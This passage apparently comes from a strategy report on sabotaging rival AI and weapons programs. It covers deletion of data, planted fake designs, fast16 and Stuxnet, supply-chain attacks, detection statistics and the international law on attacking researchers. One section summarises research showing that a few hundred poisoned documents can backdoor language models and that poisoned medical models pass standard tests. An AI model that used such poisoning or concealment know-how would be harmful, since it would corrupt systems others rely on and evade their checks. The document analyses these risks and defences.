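The chances are rarely independent. If one administrator's password opens all three connected servers, an attacker who gets it can wipe everything, and the risk is closer to 80% than to 51%. If an offline drive in a cupboard across town replaces one of those servers, the risk falls to 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. But an offline copy goes out of date. A team that updates it once a month could lose a month of recordings, and more if the person responsible forgets.

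The attacker also needs to know how many copies exist, which is hard to find out from abroad. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Israel destroyed a copy of Iran's nuclear archive in a Tehran basement during the June 2025 war. The Institute thinks the building was SPND's headquarters, but does not claim that this was the last copy. Iran had had seven years since the Mossad's raid to make more, and an obvious reason to do so. Israel and the other governments that received copies still have a fifth of the archive, but Iran cannot use those copies.

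Losing documents matters more if the attacker also kills the people who know what was in them. Experienced scientists can rewrite much of a lost archive, and new scientists can learn from a good archive what dead ones knew. Israel attacked both Iran's scientists and its archives within twelve days. Whether that was enough to destroy the knowledge depends on whether Iran has other copies, which it would keep secret.

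### Sharif University's computing center

Early on April 6, 2026, an airstrike hit the computing center of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, one of Iran's leading universities. Its president, Massoud Tajrishy, blamed the United States and Israel in an open letter to universities abroad. The university said the strike destroyed servers and "extensive research data accumulated over decades" (Sharif University of Technology, 2026).

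Tajrishy may well be right, but the letter is an appeal to other universities to condemn the attack, so its author had a reason to stress the damage. It doesn't list any lost datasets or mention backups. Researchers often keep copies on their own computers, and anything they shared with colleagues elsewhere should survive. A university computing center also holds much that is unrelated to weapons. Because a bomb destroys the machines along with the files, the damage isn't evidence of whether the attackers cared about the data.

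Bombs can do lasting harm to research materials that have no digital copy. When Iranian missiles hit Israel's Weizmann Institute in June 2025, scientists lost samples as well as equipment. A protein-design program could be similarly vulnerable if it kept its only samples in one freezer.

### Seventeen hours in Beijing

A much better documented case of destruction involved an employee rather than a foreign enemy. On the afternoon of September 3, 2024, an engineer named Wang at a Beijing technology company entered a command to delete a folder and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and erased 89 terabytes before colleagues traced the problem and stopped it. This account comes from *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), which the Chinese news site 华龙网 reprinted from the prosecutors' newspaper.

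The folder belonged to the company's AI games department. It held several models the company had developed, including some that generate 3D objects from text, along with their training data. Wang worked in a different department, which was supposed to have moved off those servers weeks earlier, but Wang's login still worked. Wang claimed to have thought nobody needed the files, but prosecutors found chat messages suggesting that Wang was secretly training a model for an acquaintance on the company's chips and wanted the space.

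The department stopped all development and put everyone to work on recovery. After nearly 20 days they had restored the great majority of the data. Auditors put the cost at a little over 160,000 yuan in wages and 40,000 yuan in computing, less than $30,000 in total. That figure excludes the value of what the department would otherwise have produced in those weeks. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and an appeal failed in June 2026.

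Wang had inside access and a whole night without interruption, at a company whose backups prosecutors later told it to improve. A foreign saboteur could hardly hope for better conditions, yet the attack caused a delay of about three weeks. Someone trying to cripple the department would presumably have attacked the backups as well, and might have done far more harm. But a state that needs years to build quieter submarines would gain little from an attack like Wang's, and would lose its insider.

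Some programs could replace deleted data without backups. If an attacker had deleted all the games that Ataraxos, the Stratego system, played against itself, the team could have generated new ones by repeating the 11-day training run.

### A flawed design for Iran

Around 2000, the CIA had a Russian engineer who had moved to the United States deliver plans for part of a nuclear weapon to Iranian officials in Vienna. The plans contained deliberate errors, and the CIA hoped that Iran would waste years on a device that could not work. The journalist James Risen described the plan, Operation Merlin, in his 2006 book *State of War*.

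According to Risen, the engineer noticed a flaw almost at once and hinted at it in a letter to the Iranians. Risen worried that Iran's scientists had corrected the errors and learned from the rest. The government disputed this account. In 2015 a jury convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, of leaking the story to Risen, and CIA witnesses at the trial defended the operation. No public evidence shows that Iran built anything from the plans, so nobody outside the two governments can tell whether Merlin delayed Iran, helped it or made no difference.

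The archive that Israel stole, which covers the same years, gives some reason to doubt that the sabotage had much effect. The Israeli officials who briefed Arnold and colleagues concluded from the archive that Iran had obtained several foreign weapon designs, refined them into its own and carried out extensive explosive tests. A team that can compare several designs and test them has a good chance of noticing that one is wrong.

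Merlin also illustrates why planting fakes is difficult. A fake has to be mostly correct, or experts will reject it, but the more of it is correct, the more it teaches a victim who finds the errors. The same applies to a rigged dataset of submarine sounds. If 99% of the recordings are real and well labelled, a rival who discovers and removes the other 1% is left with a valuable dataset.

An attacker who alters data the rival already owns avoids this problem, because the attacker doesn't have to give the rival any good data. However, the attacker must first gain access to the rival's data.

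### What poisoning experiments have found

Researchers have studied data poisoning mostly in language models, and results from 2025 suggest that it takes less false data than many had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, used poisoned documents to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data.

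In a second experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, standard tests missed the damage. Alber and colleagues replaced as little as 0.001% of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. The model gave harmful medical answers more often, yet it did as well as a clean model on the tests. The team also built a filter that caught about 92% of the harmful answers by comparing the model's answers with a database of established medical facts.

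In both studies the researchers controlled the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to gain that control from outside. Souly and colleagues planted a simple fault, and it is unclear whether more complicated ones would be as easy to plant. A sonar classifier also learns from far fewer examples than a language model does, and a specialist has listened to most of those examples.

An attacker that corrupts a rival's data also can't find out whether the sabotage worked unless it has stolen the finished system. The rival may filter the data, retrain on new recordings or switch to another method, and any of these could remove the fault without anyone having noticed it. If a navy sent its submarines past a detector because it believed it had poisoned the training data, it would be risking its crews on sabotage it had never been able to check.

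How long a fault goes undetected depends largely on what the system does. A drone whose vision system was trained on corrupted data will probably crash while its developers are testing it, and a badly designed protein will fail in the laboratory. A submarine detector is harder to test, because a navy can try it on its own submarines as often as it likes but can't arrange tests against the foreign submarines it most needs to find.

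### Web pages, protein structures and sonar recordings

The data that an attacker can reach most easily are usually the ones least worth attacking.

| | Public web text | Public scientific databases | Secret military recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching them | Anyone can publish a page | Anyone can download them, but curators vet additions | Takes an insider or a break-in |
| Checking them | Too much for people to read | Curators and thousands of users look for errors | Specialists can check each one, but few people qualify |
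| Replacing them | Download them again | Easy from another copy, very expensive to measure again | May take years at sea |

An attacker would gain nothing by stealing or deleting public web text, since everyone already has it. The attacker could corrupt it instead, but it is hard to limit the harm to a rival. A false page about medicine can end up in the training data of any company that collects web text, including companies in the attacker's own country. Only a page on a subject that a single rival cares about would avoid this, and such subjects are rare on the open web.

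The main public databases in science have even more protection. The Protein Data Bank, which was used to train AlphaFold2, holds the structures of more than 200,000 proteins and related molecules, and centers in the United States, Europe and Asia jointly run it. An attacker who destroyed one center's servers would leave the data intact elsewhere, but one who managed to alter the entries would damage drug research everywhere. Unpublished measurements from a single laboratory, like military data, lack the protection of copies shared across such centers.

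Secret recordings are the hardest data to reach, but they are also the kind that an attacker could benefit from stealing, destroying or corrupting. Secrecy adds to the risk. A program that worries about theft will want to keep few copies, since a spy might steal any of them, and this makes the data easier to destroy. Iran kept its archive in an ordinary-looking warehouse that very few officials knew about. The Mossad broke in anyway, and few people were in a position to notice. Encryption removes much of this problem because a thief can't read an encrypted copy without the key. The team can then keep more copies, as long as it doesn't lose the key.

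### Checking everything again

An attacker can also gain from the mere suspicion of tampering. Suppose a submarine program has 100,000 labelled recordings and learns that an intruder had access to them for a week. If each specialist can recheck 200 recordings a day, four specialists would need about six months to check them all, and they would label nothing new during that time.

The team could check a random sample first. If the intruder altered a fraction $f$ of the recordings, the probability that a sample of $n$ contains at least one altered recording is about

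$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If the intruder altered 1% of the recordings, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including an altered one, and one specialist can check that many in two days. If the intruder altered only 0.1%, the sample has to be ten times larger for the same chance, and checking it takes 15 days. Finding an altered recording proves that someone tampered with the data, but the team still has to look for the others. A sample with no altered recordings doesn't completely rule out tampering. These estimates also assume that the specialist recognizes an altered recording on hearing it.

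A team can find altered files with much less work if it prepared before the break-in. A computer can calculate a short code from each file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the team stored these codes offline beforehand, it can check the files against them in a few hours and see which ones have changed. The codes can't reveal data that were false when they arrived, like the plans in Operation Merlin or a poisoned web page. For those, the team has to find out where each item came from and decide whether it still trusts the source.

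Without such precautions, an attacker could delay the program by the same six months just by spreading a credible rumor of tampering, without altering anything. But the rumor would also prompt the team to tighten its security.

Suspicion of sabotage can be convenient for the victim too. When the IAEA reported in 2025 on contamination at Iran's undeclared sites, Iran replied that its security services had found further clues that sabotage was involved. The managers of a submarine detector that doesn't work could also claim that their training data had been sabotaged, and their government might spend months looking for an intruder when the real problem was a faulty microphone.

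## Can tampering with research software hold back a program unnoticed?

Tampering with research software can go unnoticed for years, but nobody has shown that it held a program back for very long. The two most sophisticated known cases, fast16 and Stuxnet, date from the 2000s. Stuxnet attacked Iran's nuclear program, and fast16 probably did too. A small AI program would be harder to fool in one way, because it can easily repeat its work. But it also relies on a lot of software written by strangers. If someone has altered the code that processes its recordings, the team will get wrong answers even if it has checked every recording.

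### Wrong answers from a correct simulation

Most malware (malicious software) of the early 2000s spread quickly and did little else. But Fast16, which SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) dates to the summer of 2005, waited until someone started one of a few engineering programs and then changed the results of the program's calculations. The errors were small and systematic, and the program otherwise seemed to work normally.

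SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, could not identify the attackers' intended targets with certainty. It searched a large collection of software from the period for the pieces of code that fast16 was built to alter, and fewer than ten files contained two or more of them. The best matches were LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions; PKPM, which models building structures; and MOHID, which models the movement of water.

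A month later, *Fast16*, from the security company Symantec, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program, but didn't confirm the other two. Symantec also found that fast16 had no effect on most of what engineers do with these programs, such as simulating car crashes. The tampering started only when the program was simulating high explosives, and the main routines changed the results only once the material was as dense as uranium becomes inside an imploding bomb. They then lowered the pressures the program calculated, slightly at first and more as the density rose.

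It isn't clear what the engineers would have concluded from this. The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book about Stuxnet, thinks that fast16 made good designs look like failures, so that engineers would try to fix a problem that did not exist (Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*). In Symantec's own test, the tampering made the simulated uranium compress more than it should have. Symantec is less sure than Zetter about the effect, and says the victims may have seen false failures, false successes or results that made no sense.

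An engineer who distrusts a result will often run the calculation again on another computer. Fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same network, so the second computer would probably have given the same wrong answer. Suppose that each computer has a 5% chance of producing a certain wrong result, for unrelated reasons. The chance that two of them both produce it is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025,$$

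or 0.25%, so agreement between them is strong evidence that the result is right. If the same malware is on both, they agree whether the result is right or wrong, and the second calculation tells the engineer nothing.

Running the same simulation on a computer outside the network would have exposed the error, and a physical experiment might have too. But David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security believes that by 2005 Iran's weapons researchers had given up experiments and were only running simulations. If so, they had nothing else to compare the results with.

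### Who made fast16, and did it work?

The evidence that the United States was involved comes mainly from a leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published files from the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of America's electronic spying. One file listed other hackers' tools that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with instructions on how to react. For fast16, the instructions were that there was nothing to see and the operators should carry on.

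The NSA therefore seems to have known about fast16 and regarded it as friendly, which would also be true if an ally had made it. Writers differ in how firmly they attribute fast16 to the United States on this evidence. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says that the United States may have developed it. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "probably US in origin" (Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*), while Zetter names the United States, Israel or another ally.

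The link to Iran is also circumstantial. SentinelLABS points to public reporting that Iran used LS-DYNA in research relevant to nuclear weapons. That reporting appears to be *Iran’s Likely Violations of Section T*, a study of Iranian computer modeling by Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024). Albright told Zetter that the date, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed all point to Iran, but he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. In June 2026, a month after Symantec's analysis, American public radio still described Iran's program only as the likely target, in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026).

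Nobody has established that fast16 did any damage. Symantec thinks it probably delayed a bomb, and Albright thinks it could have been very disruptive, but both infer this from what the code could do. If American intelligence is right that Iran's weapons work stopped in 2003, two years before this version of fast16 was finished, there may have been little left to disrupt, though Israeli and German intelligence believe the work resumed in 2005. Documents from Iran's archive show that the weapons program had design problems before 2003, so even the engineers might not be able to tell from their own records which later failures fast16 caused.

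The best clue to whether the victims noticed is in the code of Fast16, which contains instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software. Its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw strange results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then adapted Fast16 to match. If so, the engineers noticed a problem but didn't suspect sabotage. The attackers would also have needed a continuing source of information about which version the engineers were using, and finding one may have been harder than writing Fast16.

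### Stuxnet's thousand centrifuges

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges by raising the pressure inside them and making them spin out of control, while the operators' screens showed that everything was normal. According to Zetter, a Dutch mole secretly installed it in Iran in the fall of 2007. The attackers chose gradual damage over trying to wreck every centrifuge at once, so that the engineers would not find the cause. SentinelLABS says fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. Zetter disagrees because both were already in development in 2005, and thinks they belonged to the same campaign.

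The usual figure for the damage comes from international inspectors' reports. In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security noticed that Iran had taken six groups of 164 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, and suggested that Stuxnet had broken them. Iran had installed about 8,700 centrifuges by then, so the share was

$$\frac{6 \times 164}{8{,}700} = \frac{984}{8{,}700} \approx 11\%.$$

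This matches the percentage that MIRI gives. The percentage is an estimate, since inspectors could see that the machines were gone but not what had broken them. The Institute thought that about 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke in a normal year, so Stuxnet may have done about as much damage as a year of ordinary wear.

Experts disagree about how long this delayed Iran. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the American government's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that some experts inside and outside the government doubted them. Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found in the inspectors' figures that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while Stuxnet was supposed to be destroying it. Jon Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, concluded that an enormous effort by powerful states had produced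 only a temporary slowdown.

Growth alone doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed, because Iran's enrichment program might have grown faster without it. But a two-year delay should show up more clearly in the figures. A delay of some months seems more likely, though there is no good way to confirm it.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. Rumors on Chinese social media had put the damage at 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. A month later, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

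According to ByteDance, the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated computing resources and altered code that other people were using. The intern reportedly denied it. An anonymous letter posted online said the interference had lasted two months and wasted the work of nearly 30 people. ByteDance has not published the technical evidence, so outsiders can't check how long the team took to realize that someone was interfering.

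If two months is right, the sabotage lasted far longer than the Beijing engineer's deletion of 89 terabytes, which colleagues traced and stopped within a day. The altered code could pass for the ordinary bugs that researchers spend much of their time chasing. The ByteDance case also suggests that such sabotage requires legitimate access and skill. The person accused had access and was evidently very good at the work, since a paper with the intern as first author won a best paper award that December at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. A foreign government would have to recruit someone like that or find another way in.

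### Libraries that everyone installs

Shared software is one such way in, because a team that installs a library trusts everyone who can change it. CAIS describes a wave of attacks in early 2026 on software that the AI industry relies on, in which hackers stole private data and put backdoors on developers' computers. The hackers got into Mercor through one of the tampered libraries, LiteLLM, which lets a program switch between different companies' language models.

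In one of the largest attacks, at the end of March, hackers tampered with Axios, a free library for sending requests over the web. The malicious versions stayed available for about three hours. Google attributed the attack to hackers linked to North Korea. Axios isn't specific to AI, but AI developers were exposed because so many programs use it.

These attacks were thefts, and a thief can collect a great many passwords in three hours. A saboteur has to keep changing a research program's results for months. A backdoor could allow that, provided that nobody looked for it after the attack on the library became public.

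Popular libraries also have many users who might notice a problem. In the best-known case, someone spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and planted a backdoor in it in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logging in to a computer took half a second longer than it should. The first tampered version had been out for about five weeks, but most Linux systems had not yet installed it.

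Someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to a public malware-scanning site in October 2017, and by spring 2026 only one of the site's scanners flagged it, with low confidence. Very few computers had run fast16, so few people had a reason to look. Tampering with a library that only a dozen sonar researchers use would be similarly hard to notice. But the saboteur would first have to learn that the library existed and that the target team used it.

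### Would a small AI team notice?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, points out that training is unpredictable enough to help hide sabotage. A network starts from random weights and usually sees its training data in random order, so two runs of the same code produce somewhat different systems. The developers of a very large model don't know in advance exactly how good it will be, and they can hardly afford to train it twice. If it disappoints them, the cause could be a bad idea, a bug or sabotage. Iran's existing design problems may have hidden fast16 in the same way.

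MIRI replied that developers of frontier models would notice and go back to an earlier version. This argument is stronger for many specialized systems, because they have little code to inspect and a clear test of success, such as whether a racing drone flies through a gate.

Specialized systems are also cheap to retrain. Suppose a team suspects its software and has a clean copy on a separate computer. It trains the system $n$ times with each copy and compares the average scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the tampering lowers the average by $\delta$, the team needs roughly

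$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs with each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. (The formula is a little optimistic when $n$ is very small.)

If a detector's accuracy varies by one percentage point from run to run, tampering that lowers it by two points would show up after about four runs with each copy of the software. At $8,000 per run, about what it cost to train the Stratego system Ataraxos, the test would cost $64,000. Detecting a drop of half a point would take 64 runs with each copy, or about $1 million. A saboteur can therefore hide by doing less harm, but lowering accuracy by half a point is seldom worth a secret operation. The exception is a fault that affects only one kind of submarine, because it would barely change the average score.

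The test works only if the clean copy is actually clean. Fast16 shows how that can go wrong, since a team that compares two tampered computers will find no difference. The team also has to suspect a problem. If the tampering starts before the first experiment, nobody knows what a good score would be, so researchers may conclude that a promising method doesn't work and drop it. They are then unlikely to rerun the experiment, so easy reruns give little protection. This is probably the most damaging thing that altered software could do to a small research program.

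AI makes inspection easier. SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade came across fast16 in 2019 but could not decipher it for years. According to Zetter, AI helped him and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, work out what it did. A small team can now have AI agents read all of its own code, and much of the code it installs, to look for changes that nobody on the team made. But AI also helps attackers. CAIS points out that language models make successful cyberattacks much easier and that attackers can run many copies of a model at once.

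### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gives a more general reason to expect limited results. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that secret cyber operations face a trade-off between speed (how soon the operation has an effect), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how well the attacker can determine what happens and to whom).

The trade-off exists because the attacker is secretly using someone else's system. Learning how the system works takes time, and an attacker who hurries may get the wrong effect or none. One who aims for more harm is more likely to alert the victim or hit something by accident. Gains in speed, impact or control therefore tend to reduce the other two, and most operations end up too slow, too weak or too erratic to achieve much.

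Maschmeyer tested the argument on Russian operations against Ukraine. After many months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity for up to six hours in December 2015, and for about an hour in part of Kyiv a year later. In June 2017, Russia carried out a software supply-chain attack by tampering with an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The malware, NotPetya, got out of control and spread around the world within hours, and its victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft. The American government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

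Fast16 came to light five years after Maschmeyer's article, but it fits the pattern well.

| Operation | Speed | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Slow: tailored to up to ten software versions | Small errors, with no known damage | High: built to stay inside one network |
| Stuxnet | Slow: about two years from early preparations to release | About 1,000 centrifuges | High at first, then it spread beyond Natanz |
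| NotPetya | Fast once released | Billions of dollars | Very poor |

The makers of fast16 limited its spread to keep it secret. It did not install itself on any computer that had one of 18 security products.

A small AI program is hard to sabotage through its software mainly because the software changes so quickly. A nuclear program may use the same simulation software for years, whereas a drone team can rewrite its training code in a month and train a new system in an afternoon. If an attacker needs a year to study the code, the team will have replaced it by then. Wildeford and Delaney also argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer can move training to another site after an attack. A team with ten chips might do this in a day.

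The attacker could save time by tampering with a library that everyone uses, but it would have less control over whom it harms, since its own researchers and its allies' researchers probably install the same library. Careful tampering is better suited to a long-running program, such as a submarine detector that a navy keeps improving for 20 years on the same secret network. AI may weaken this trade-off between speed and control, since agents that can read unfamiliar code in minutes would save the attacker much of the preparation that slowed earlier operations.

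### After someone finds it

Zetter writes that Stuxnet went undetected for three years and that people discovered it only after it had spread outside Natanz and made other computers crash. Iran could then remove the malware and install new centrifuges. An AI team would have less to repair. Suppose that it ran 300 experiments on tampered software, each taking four hours on one chip. With ten chips, it could repeat them all in

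$$\frac{300 \times 4}{10} = 120 \text{ hours},$$

or five days. Decisions the team made because of the false results would take longer to undo. It may have spent a year on the wrong method, or let the one person who understood the right one leave.

Once tampering is discovered, the attacker usually loses access. Barzashka argues that Stuxnet made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear plants, which would have made later attacks harder. But stricter security also slows the victim down, because researchers who can't freely install software or move files between computers get less done.

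Engineers can keep distrusting their equipment after the malware is gone. Zetter says that after Stuxnet, Iranian engineers suspected sabotage whenever their equipment had a glitch. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that China could insert malicious code into American training runs or merely claim to have done so, and that either might stop the United States from trusting its own models with sensitive work. The Chinese security company Antiy even interprets the publication of fast16 as psychological warfare, as the title of its *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* indicates. SentinelOne published its findings during a war with Iran, which isn't evidence that any government asked it to, but Zetter also thinks the news will remind Iranian engineers that digital sabotage can reach them.

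Sabotage software can spread to bystanders, leaving them with copies of it. Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by September 2010, some 40% of them outside Iran. Most were barely harmed, because Stuxnet damaged only machinery set up like the centrifuges at Natanz. But anyone could study the copies, and WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) describes the code as a blueprint that others could still follow. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reports that a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2026, apparently pieced together from public copies with the help of AI.

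Fast16's old code is probably a minor danger, because its central component doesn't run on Windows 7 or anything newer and few people run the uranium simulations it targets. The idea of changing a rival's results on every computer that might check them is easier to reuse. Symantec says it doesn't know whether a modern version exists.

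## Does international law protect researchers, data and code?

International law forbids states from killing each other's researchers in peacetime. In war it still protects most civilian researchers, but lawyers disagree about those who hold key jobs in a weapons program. Data and code have much weaker protection, and governments do not agree on whether erasing a file counts as an attack.

### Killing and sabotage in peacetime

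Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. W. Hays Parks, who headed the international law branch of the US Army's legal office, applied this rule to individuals in his memorandum *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989). He wrote that in peacetime, both private citizens and public figures are immune from deliberate violence by another country's agents. Lawyers still argue about the memorandum.

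The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States, Israel and Iran have all joined, also forbids arbitrary killing. The American government denies that the treaty binds it abroad. The European Court of Human Rights has read a similar treaty more broadly, and in 2021 it held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, in London.

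The United States has its own ban on assassination, which President Gerald Ford issued in February 1976 after revelations about American operations to kill people, according to Articles of War's *Assassination in the Law of War*. President Reagan's version, Executive Order 12333, is still in force. The ban is weaker than it sounds, because a president can revoke an executive order and neither version defines assassination. Parks took assassination to mean murder for political purposes, which international law would prohibit anyway. He also thought the order left the president free to use force in self-defense, even in peacetime, against people who pose an immediate threat.

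Tampering with data or code is harder to classify. Most lawyers would call Stuxnet a use of force because it broke centrifuges, but erasing a dataset causes no physical damage. The victim state could instead claim that the attacker violated its sovereignty. France and Germany accept that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty, but Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that such operations can break.

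The victim could also invoke the rule of non-intervention, which forbids states to coerce one another on matters each may decide for itself, including armament. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's weapons only by rules that state has accepted. Forcing a rival to give up a submarine detector could therefore be unlawful intervention. It is less clear whether secret sabotage is coercion, because a navy that never learns its dataset was poisoned hasn't given in to pressure. Some lawyers think it is enough that the navy lost control over its own program. Copying the data is ordinary espionage, which no general rule of international law forbids.

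### Self-defense against a forecast

A state that uses force to stop a future weapon will usually claim self-defense. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and many governments, including the US government, also accept it against an imminent attack. Preventive force goes beyond both, because the attack may be years away and may never come. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

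Some lawyers would let a state act earlier if waiting would mean losing its last chance to defend itself. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts accepted this view, but only if the other side was clearly committed to attacking.

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 tested these limits. The Arms Control Association reported that neither Israel nor the United States had presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. President Macron of France said the American strikes were not legal. International lawyers said in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog, a German legal blog, that "preventive self-defense" had no legal foundation.

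One way around the problem is to argue that the war had already begun. A defense of Israel published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that Iran and Israel were already in an armed conflict because Iran had fired more than 180 missiles at Israel in October 2024. On this view, Israel didn't have to show that each new target posed an imminent threat. Others may doubt that the conflict lasted through the quiet months that followed. The argument also doesn't help a state that is at peace with its rival, as the United States and China are.

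Self-defense is an even weaker justification for sabotaging a specialized AI program than for sabotaging Iran's nuclear program. An unfinished submarine detector harms nobody, and a finished one only finds submarines, which someone must then decide to sink. Iran had also promised in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, whereas no comparable treaty forbids countries from building submarine detectors.

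### What changes in war

Once an armed conflict begins, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds both sides equally. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a 2026 guide to targeting in the Iran war, takes the view that the United States and Israel broke the UN Charter by starting that war, but it applies the same targeting rules to them and to Iran.

Under the targeting rules, a state that starts a war illegally may therefore kill soldiers it could not lawfully have attacked the day before. The UN Human Rights Committee tries to address this by treating every death that results from a war of aggression as a violation of the right to life, but governments do not have to accept its interpretation.

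The two most important targeting rules here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules in detail. Israel, Iran and the United States never joined it, but most of its targeting rules bind them as customary law.

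Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. No treaty defines this, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent five years consulting experts. They failed to agree, and in 2009 the ICRC published its own guidance, under which a civilian's act has to pass three tests:

- Harm: the act is likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy.
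- Direct causation: the act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a military operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the act is designed to help one side in the conflict and hurt the other.

Direct causation is the hardest requirement to apply to researchers. The ICRC treats designing and making weapons as building up the capacity to fight, which is only indirect participation. Workers in an ammunition factory are therefore civilians, even though the army could not fight without them. An enemy may bomb the factory while they are inside, but must count them as civilians when judging proportionality and may not attack them at home.

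### Four researchers

Suppose that two countries are at war and one of them wants to kill four people who work on the other's AI.

A navy officer who trains the submarine detector is a lawful target at any time, even if the officer has never fired a weapon. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) allows attacks on members of the armed forces while they are eating or sleeping, unless they have surrendered, been captured or been put out of action by wounds.

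A civilian who does the same work is a much harder case. Under the ICRC's guidance this person is normally protected, because training a detector builds military capacity. But research and fighting can be very hard to separate in AI. The operators of SensorMAX retrained it during the exercise near Hawaii and sent the update to a helicopter. A civilian who did that during a real hunt would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities even by the ICRC's standard, because the work would be part of a particular operation.

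A company engineer who works on a general model with both military and civilian users will nearly always be protected, because improving the model for everyone isn't designed to hurt a particular enemy. That could change if the engineer adapted the model to pick targets for a planned attack. The data center that runs the model may also be a lawful target because of its military use, which would put the engineer in danger at work.

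Under almost any view of the law, university researchers are protected from attack even if a military adopts a method they published. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point who took part in the ICRC's meetings, accepts broader grounds for attack than the ICRC does. But in *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025), he writes that researchers do not become targets merely because their work turns out to be useful for a weapon, even if it contributes to the weapon. He says they must be working in order to produce or use it.

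### Parks, Schmitt and the killings of 2025

Lawyers disagree most about civilian weapons scientists. Parks considered them lawful targets in wartime if they held key positions in a program vital to the war. More than 90% of the people on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, were civilians. Parks thought that the project's importance had made them lawful targets and that killing them would not have been assassination.

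Frazier misreads Parks, at least for wartime, as saying that targeting such scientists would violate the limits on assassination. The Pentagon's manual defines members of the armed forces and some other groups, such as militias, as combatants. That includes a scientist in uniform but not a civilian employee, whereas Frazier writes that the manual defines scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants.

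Parks suggested a rule of thumb: ask whether a government has excused someone from military service because the person's civilian job is worth more to the war. This test seems far too broad for AI, because in 2022 Russia excused many programmers from its mobilization, along with bank employees and journalists. Parks acknowledged that no treaty settled the matter and that governments had usually decided it by policy rather than law.

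Schmitt asks how indispensable a person's work is to the use of force against the enemy. For a nuclear scientist, this depends on factors such as how close the program is to a weapon and the scientist's role in it. Schmitt did not have enough facts to judge Israel's killings of Iranian scientists in June 2025, but leaned toward considering them lawful. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE is more definite and classes the scientists at SPND, Iran's weapons research organization, as direct participants in hostilities because of their exceptional expertise. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) follows the ICRC and treats the scientists' participation as indirect.

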